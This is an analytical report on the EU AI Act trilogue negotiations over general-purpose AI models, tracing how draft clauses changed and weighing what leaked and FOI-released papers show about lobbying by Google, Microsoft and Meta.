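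The switch to delegated acts was a concession to Parliament, which can veto a delegated act but not an implementing act. The presidency had told governments that it intended to insist on implementing acts, but asked in which of six cases they could accept delegated acts instead. The 6 December paper uses delegated acts for two of the six, the compute threshold and the criteria for designating a model, but keeps implementing acts for approving the codes of practice. Because the editing was again hasty, the new delegated acts still refer to Article 74(2), which the November text used for implementing acts.

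Kutterer's account of the deal draws on a slightly later text, which the presidency distributed on 7 December. Its threshold of 10^25 and its definition of systemic risk are the same as in v4. Kutterer links to a copy on Contexte's website, so Contexte published at least one of the negotiating papers. The rules are Articles 52a to 52e in the January 2024 table and were finally renumbered as Articles 51 to 56. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the AI Office would start enforcing the rules for GPAI providers on 2 August.

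### Who asked for the changes?

The drafts rarely show who proposed a clause. In the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* of 6 December, a recital explaining how detailed the summary of training content should be is labelled "proposed by EP". The new threshold has no such label. The bold type is little help, because it marks changes from the Commission's second version, not from the presidency's text of 28 November. A clause that differs between the texts of 28 November and 6 December may have changed in the Commission's version first.

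A lower threshold fits Parliament's wish to cover more models, and moving evaluation to the upper tier fits the three governments' wish for lighter rules, so the two changes could have been a trade. They could also have had separate causes, or the Commission could have chosen 10^25 for technical reasons. Evidence from lobbying does not establish which explanation is right. Google (2023) had called compute and user numbers unsuitable as thresholds, but the negotiators kept compute as a trigger and user numbers as a criterion.

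The Commission's second version would at least show whether the number had changed before v4, but in January 2024 Kutterer described the Commission's proposals as "not publicly available".

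## What do the documents show about lobbying, and how did campaigners and researchers use them?

The negotiating tables record the institutions' positions but not lobbying, so a clause that came from a company looks the same as one that came from an official. Anyone tracing a company's influence has to obtain the company's own papers and compare them with successive drafts.

Some of those papers are public because the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory obtained them through freedom-of-information requests to the Swedish government for its November 2023 study, *Byte by byte*. Google, Microsoft and Meta had sent these position papers to the member states during the trilogues, and the group published them in full. The papers were officially released, not leaked, and they cover only what one government had received in writing. They don't show what the companies told other governments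 or said in meetings.

### Counting the meetings

The study counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics or a research institute. Google had ten meetings with commissioners and their private offices. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) registered 277 meetings on AI, 185 of them with industry and trade associations. Industry's share rose from 56 per cent in 2019–2022 to 67 per cent, while civil society's fell from 13 per cent to about 10 per cent.

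The Parliament figures come from members' published meeting records, which Parltrack, a project that collects data on the Parliament, copied on 12 October 2023. The records covered 51,846 meetings, 12,924 of them in 2023. The researchers counted a meeting as about AI if its title or "related" field mentioned AI in any language. They sorted the lobbyists into categories using public information, and left the category blank where they found none. The study explains its Commission count in less detail.

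This is good enough for rough proportions, but it misses meetings that members did not register or described in other words, and it puts a small European software firm in the same category as Google. The bigger problem is that MEPs held 225 of the 277 meetings before Parliament's vote in June, so at most 52 fell during the trilogues. The meetings peaked at 67 in March, when the lead negotiators wanted to classify systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. The Commission's meetings are more relevant because they peaked in June and July, just as the trilogues began.

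Neither count covers national governments, three of which nearly brought down the rules on foundation models in November. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act*, a press statement issued during the final talks, nevertheless called that turnaround "the result of Big Tech's intense lobbying" and cited the Commission figure as 86 per cent. The meeting counts cannot support that claim. The study itself offers another explanation, that France and Germany hoped to build up their own AI companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Mistral's co-founding adviser, Cédric O, was a former French digital minister.

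The content of the meetings is mostly unknown, because freedom-of-information requests do not cover MEPs' meetings, but some minutes of the Commission's meetings are available. In March 2023 Microsoft told Commission officials that the law should address "the risk of the applications and not … the technology". France, Germany and Italy made almost the same argument in November. The Commission had already based its 2021 proposal on this argument, before ChatGPT was released, so the three governments could have adopted it without Microsoft's influence.

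### Meta's fourth column

Meta sent the member states a 134-page document modelled on the negotiators' table. Meta replaced the draft agreement in the fourth column with "Meta's suggestion" and gave reasons for rewording dozens of articles and sub-articles.

A page of Meta's table could be mistaken for part of the negotiators' four-column document, but Meta could have made it without seeing a secret draft. The three institutions' texts, which filled the other columns, were all public by mid-June 2023. The table does show how much work Meta was able to put into its lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that rights groups, with far less money and staff, struggle to match that level of detail.

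The format also suits the way a trilogue works. *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation*, a September 2023 paper from German industry, assumed that a point stood a chance only if one of the institutions had already raised it. If so, a lobbyist should choose the best of the existing columns and propose small edits to it. The Polish employers' confederation Lewiatan did this openly, heading its advice on the law's scope "EP position amended".

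The large companies disagreed on which column was better. Microsoft thought the Council's text would treat many harmless general-purpose systems as high-risk. It preferred Parliament's "more targeted approach" but wanted some duties removed. Google preferred the Council's approach, which regulated systems according to their use.

### What the companies asked for and what they got

Microsoft wanted negotiators to delete the references to independent experts from the duties on foundation models. Microsoft, Google and Meta all opposed the summary of copyrighted training data. Microsoft called it "disproportionate and burdensome", Google called it "unnecessary and difficult to implement", and Meta thought the AI Act was the wrong place to regulate copyright. Microsoft also asked for a focus on energy efficiency instead of environmental impact, and Google and Meta objected to the environmental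 reporting too.

In October Google commented on the presidency's new tiers. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) gives the example of two models trained with the same amount of compute. One developer checks its data for bias and keeps testing its model for safety, while the other does neither. A compute threshold treats the models alike although their risks are very different. Google wanted the tiers to be based on performance instead, much as crash tests are used to judge cars. But it conceded that the field had no commonly agreed tests, and it opposed compulsory testing by outsiders, which weakens the comparison because outside bodies crash-test cars.

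According to the study, Google also wanted negotiators to reject the tier for advanced foundation models. In the version of the paper on the group's website, Google instead rejects the tier for general-purpose systems used "at scale". For the most advanced models, it proposes a code of practice that the Commission would draw up with industry and AI experts. The study quotes slightly different words, so it may rely on another version.

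| Request | Who made it | What happened in the drafts | Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compulsory outside experts | Microsoft, Google | October outline had vetted outside testers; the 28 November text did not | Providers may test their own models |
| No summary of copyrighted training data | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Summary stayed in every draft from October | Public summary of training content |
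| Energy efficiency, not environmental impact | Microsoft | No energy duty on 28 November; a reporting duty on 6 December | Energy consumption in the technical documentation |
| No compute threshold | Google | 10^26 FLOPs, then 10^25 | 10^25 |
| No tier for systems "at scale" | Google | User numbers moved into the test for the upper tier of models | No such tier; business users are one criterion |
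| A code of practice for the most advanced models | Google | Duties in law, with a code as a way to show compliance | Same |
| Labels only for images, audio and video, or for deepfakes | Microsoft, Google | October outline covered all generated output | Marking duty covers text as well |

The companies lost on copyright, compute and the labelling of text, though they made a small gain on copyright. Google had asked for protection of trade secrets, and according to Euractiv, whose report Open Future quoted on 7 December, the summary was to be "without prejudice of trade secrets". The result on energy is mixed, because the Act still requires the companies to produce a figure, but only for energy consumption, which is narrower than environmental impact.

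Their best result was on outside testing. The presidency's outline of 17 October, in the Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), would have required providers to have very capable models tested externally and to send the results to the AI Office. By 7 November, according to Akin Gump, the draft allowed internal testers.

But the companies were not alone in asking for this. POLITICO reported that the US government had sent European policymakers its own "suggested edits" in August, including one that the experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. France was already complaining that the obligations were too strict. Google also raised the practical objection that too few people were qualified to do the testing. Any of these could explain the change.

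The code of practice is even weaker evidence, because the October outline already included a voluntary code that providers would draft together and the Commission would endorse. At most, Google helped preserve an existing idea.

Resemblance between a group's proposal and a later policy does not by itself prove influence. When Open Future heard of the Commission's two-tier plan in early October, it noted that the plan resembled the approach in its own July policy paper. If resemblance were enough, open-source campaigners would be credited with the tiers, which Google was attacking.

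### Did Microsoft have inside knowledge?

The study's most specific accusation is that Microsoft clearly had insider knowledge of the talks. In an "updated position" sent to member states and dated 13 October 2023, Microsoft wrote that the Act should focus "only on the most capable category of models on the market and anticipated". Corporate Europe Observatory pointed out that the tiered approach did not become publicly known until 17 October.

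The date is wrong. Open Future's note about the two-tier plan, based on a report by Contexte, is from 3 October and says the member states would hear of the plan on 6 October. On that day Bloomberg's *Biggest AI Systems Poised for Stricter Set of EU Rules* (2023) reported that negotiators had backed extra constraints on the largest systems, and compared the idea with the Digital Services Act, which puts the strictest duties on the biggest platforms. Bloomberg's sources said nobody had yet drafted a text of the agreement. Microsoft could have based its sentence on either report.

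It could also have heard from a government, because the presidency consulted the national delegations from 4 to 12 October, both in the working party and informally. This would be inside knowledge, but of a kind that is very common in Brussels. The phrase "most capable" was not new either. Corporate Europe Observatory itself reported that Google had already used it in early September to argue for rules that would cover only the most capable models, and only in high-risk uses.

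One word Microsoft used about models, "anticipated", does fit the accusation. Four days later, the presidency's outline tied its threshold to the best models expected in 2024 or 2025. Neither Open Future's note nor Bloomberg's article mentions future models. But a company about to release such models might well think of them without any help, so I would not put much weight on the word.

Google's October paper is better evidence that a company had detailed information. It uses the presidency's names for both upper tiers and argues against the presidency's possible measures one by one: compute, user numbers, the amount of training data and the number of high-risk applications built on a model. It also objects to outside testing before and after release. Corporate Europe Observatory dates the paper "a couple of days" after Microsoft's, so it could have come before the note of 17 October or just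 after it. If it came before, someone had probably described or shown the outline to Google; otherwise, Google could have used Euractiv's report or a leaked copy. The study prints no response from either company.

### The fight over the high-risk filter

Campaigners put at least as much effort into a different clause. Under the Commission's proposal, any system intended for a use on the law's list, such as screening job applicants, was automatically high-risk. Parliament and the Council each added a filter that exempted some of these systems from the high-risk category. The Council's version exempted a system if its output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament's version let developers decide that their system posed no significant risk, but they had to notify a national authority, which had three months to respond.

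In Access Now's *Joint statement*, civil society groups, including Corporate Europe Observatory, called on the negotiators to restore the Commission's text. They argued that a company should not decide for itself whether the law applies to it, that countries would interpret the exception differently, and that careful developers would lose out to unscrupulous ones. BEUC's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023) dates the statement to 7 September and gives the number of signatories as 118.

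The groups did not need a leak to write their statement, since its footnote quotes only the Council and Parliament mandates. *Byte by byte* presents the statement as an immediate reaction to a later Commission compromise, but the statement itself attacks the two mandates. The presidency's own compromise, set out in a note of 25 September (Council of the European Union, 2023), kept the filter, under which listed systems would be high-risk unless, exceptionally, they posed no significant risk of harm.

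Parliament's own lawyers then criticised the compromise. They wrote that it "leaves wide room to producers to decide autonomously" whether their systems are high-risk, and that this appeared to conflict with the aim of the law. Euractiv reported on their paper, and a reader of the report requested access to it. Parliament replied that its Legal Service had not given a formal opinion, as Schmalenberger (2023) shows in *The EU Parliament’s legal office opinion on high-risk classification ‘filters’*. It had found an informal "non-paper" of 13 October, which it put in its public register. *Byte by byte* therefore overstates the paper's status by calling it a "legal opinion".

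This was an unusually good result for an access request. Schmalenberger's June request for the trilogue table had gone much less smoothly. This time a press report had given the subject and exact date, so the document was easy to identify, and Parliament published it without invoking any exception.

It made little difference to the law. Parliament's leading negotiators revised the filter but kept it, as Digital Watch's *EU’s AI Act* reported, and the institutions agreed on it in late October. Microsoft had wanted to drop the notification to authorities and let companies keep an internal assessment, available on request. The Act adopted in 2024 partly matches that proposal. Providers who rely on the exception must document their assessment and hand it over if an authority asks, but they must also register the system in an EU database.

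### Researchers and other readers

On 1 December 2023, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) published *Towards compromise*, a complete proposal for the rules on foundation models. Its researchers looked for common ground between Parliament's mandate, the Spanish presidency's tiers and the paper by France, Germany and Italy, and concluded that all three provided for some form of transparency. So they proposed a public transparency report for every model and listed its contents. For many items they cited the source, often with the number of the Parliament amendment.

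They also estimated the cost of each item in the report, because companies had complained about the burden in general terms. They rated three of the sixteen items (the data sources, the summary of the data, and the risks with their mitigations) as "some" cost and the other thirteen as "minimal". They left out the cost of lawyers, a serious omission when the law's meaning was still unsettled. For models with a large impact on society, they added duties such as internal red-teaming and access for independent auditors.

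Stanford's proposal for routine audits suggests how difficult it was to work from outside the negotiations. It cited "the Spanish position on the tiered approach" as its source for this duty, but was apparently based on an older version. The presidency had proposed routine audits in October and dropped them in its text of 28 November, three days before Stanford's proposal. The proposal also based the tiers on a model's demonstrated effect on society, for example the number of users or of applications built on it, but the negotiators chose compute as the automatic trigger.

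Open Future focused more narrowly on how the drafts would treat open-source developers. It judged them against the July policy paper, which is on the website of EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models. Under the paper's proposals, putting open-source AI components in a public repository would not bring a developer under the Act, and the duties for foundation models would depend on how the models were developed. The December compromise went a long way towards these proposals. Open Future learned of the compromise from the press, as it had of the two-tier plan.

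Others argued about the drafts in public. Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act foundation models from gridlock to go ahead* supported the tiered approach, arguing that a small company building on a model may be unable to fix flaws in the model itself. DOT Europe, an association of internet companies, and other industry groups objected on 27 November to the labels "highly capable" and "high impact", saying that the criteria had no clear link to risk. The "high impact" label had entered the talks only that month.

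Diplo, a foundation that trains diplomats, published a table that replaced the secret fourth column with a compromise written by its own software, DiploAI. The table was online by September 2023 and was reissued in a more structured form as *Survey of amendments* in December. Its first three columns contain the three public texts and are a convenient reference. The fourth shows the risk of letting software smooth out legal language. Where Parliament's recital 1a refers to "the distribution" of AI's benefits across society, the software wrote "equitable distribution", which no institution had proposed. Diplo labelled the column clearly, but readers could learn nothing from it about the real talks, in which negotiators had been agreeing text since July.

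### Whom do the leaks serve?

Leaks arguably help mostly people who are already well placed. Only subscribers can read Contexte's articles, and a four-column table takes hours to read, even for someone who knows the law. A company with full-time lobbyists can send governments new wording within days, as Google did in October, but a small rights group probably cannot.

The problem with this argument is that those readers had other sources. Google met commissioners or their staff ten times in 2023, and Google and Microsoft both wrote directly to the member states. The General Court had refused in 2018 to accept unproven outside pressure as a reason for secrecy, and in 2023 companies applied pressure even though the four-column documents were still unpublished. A company that can ask an official what is in the draft gains little from reading it in the press. Open Future, Schmalenberger and the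 Stanford researchers gained much more, even from second-hand reports.

Leaks narrow the gap most when anyone can download the document in time, whereas a document that only one newsroom has seen helps its subscribers first. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the institutions to end the secrecy themselves, and thousands of people signed its petition with LobbyControl, a German transparency group. Google had been arguing with governments about the tiers since October 2023, but the wider public had to wait until 6 December, the day the final trilogue opened, for POLITICO to publish the compromise on general-purpose models.
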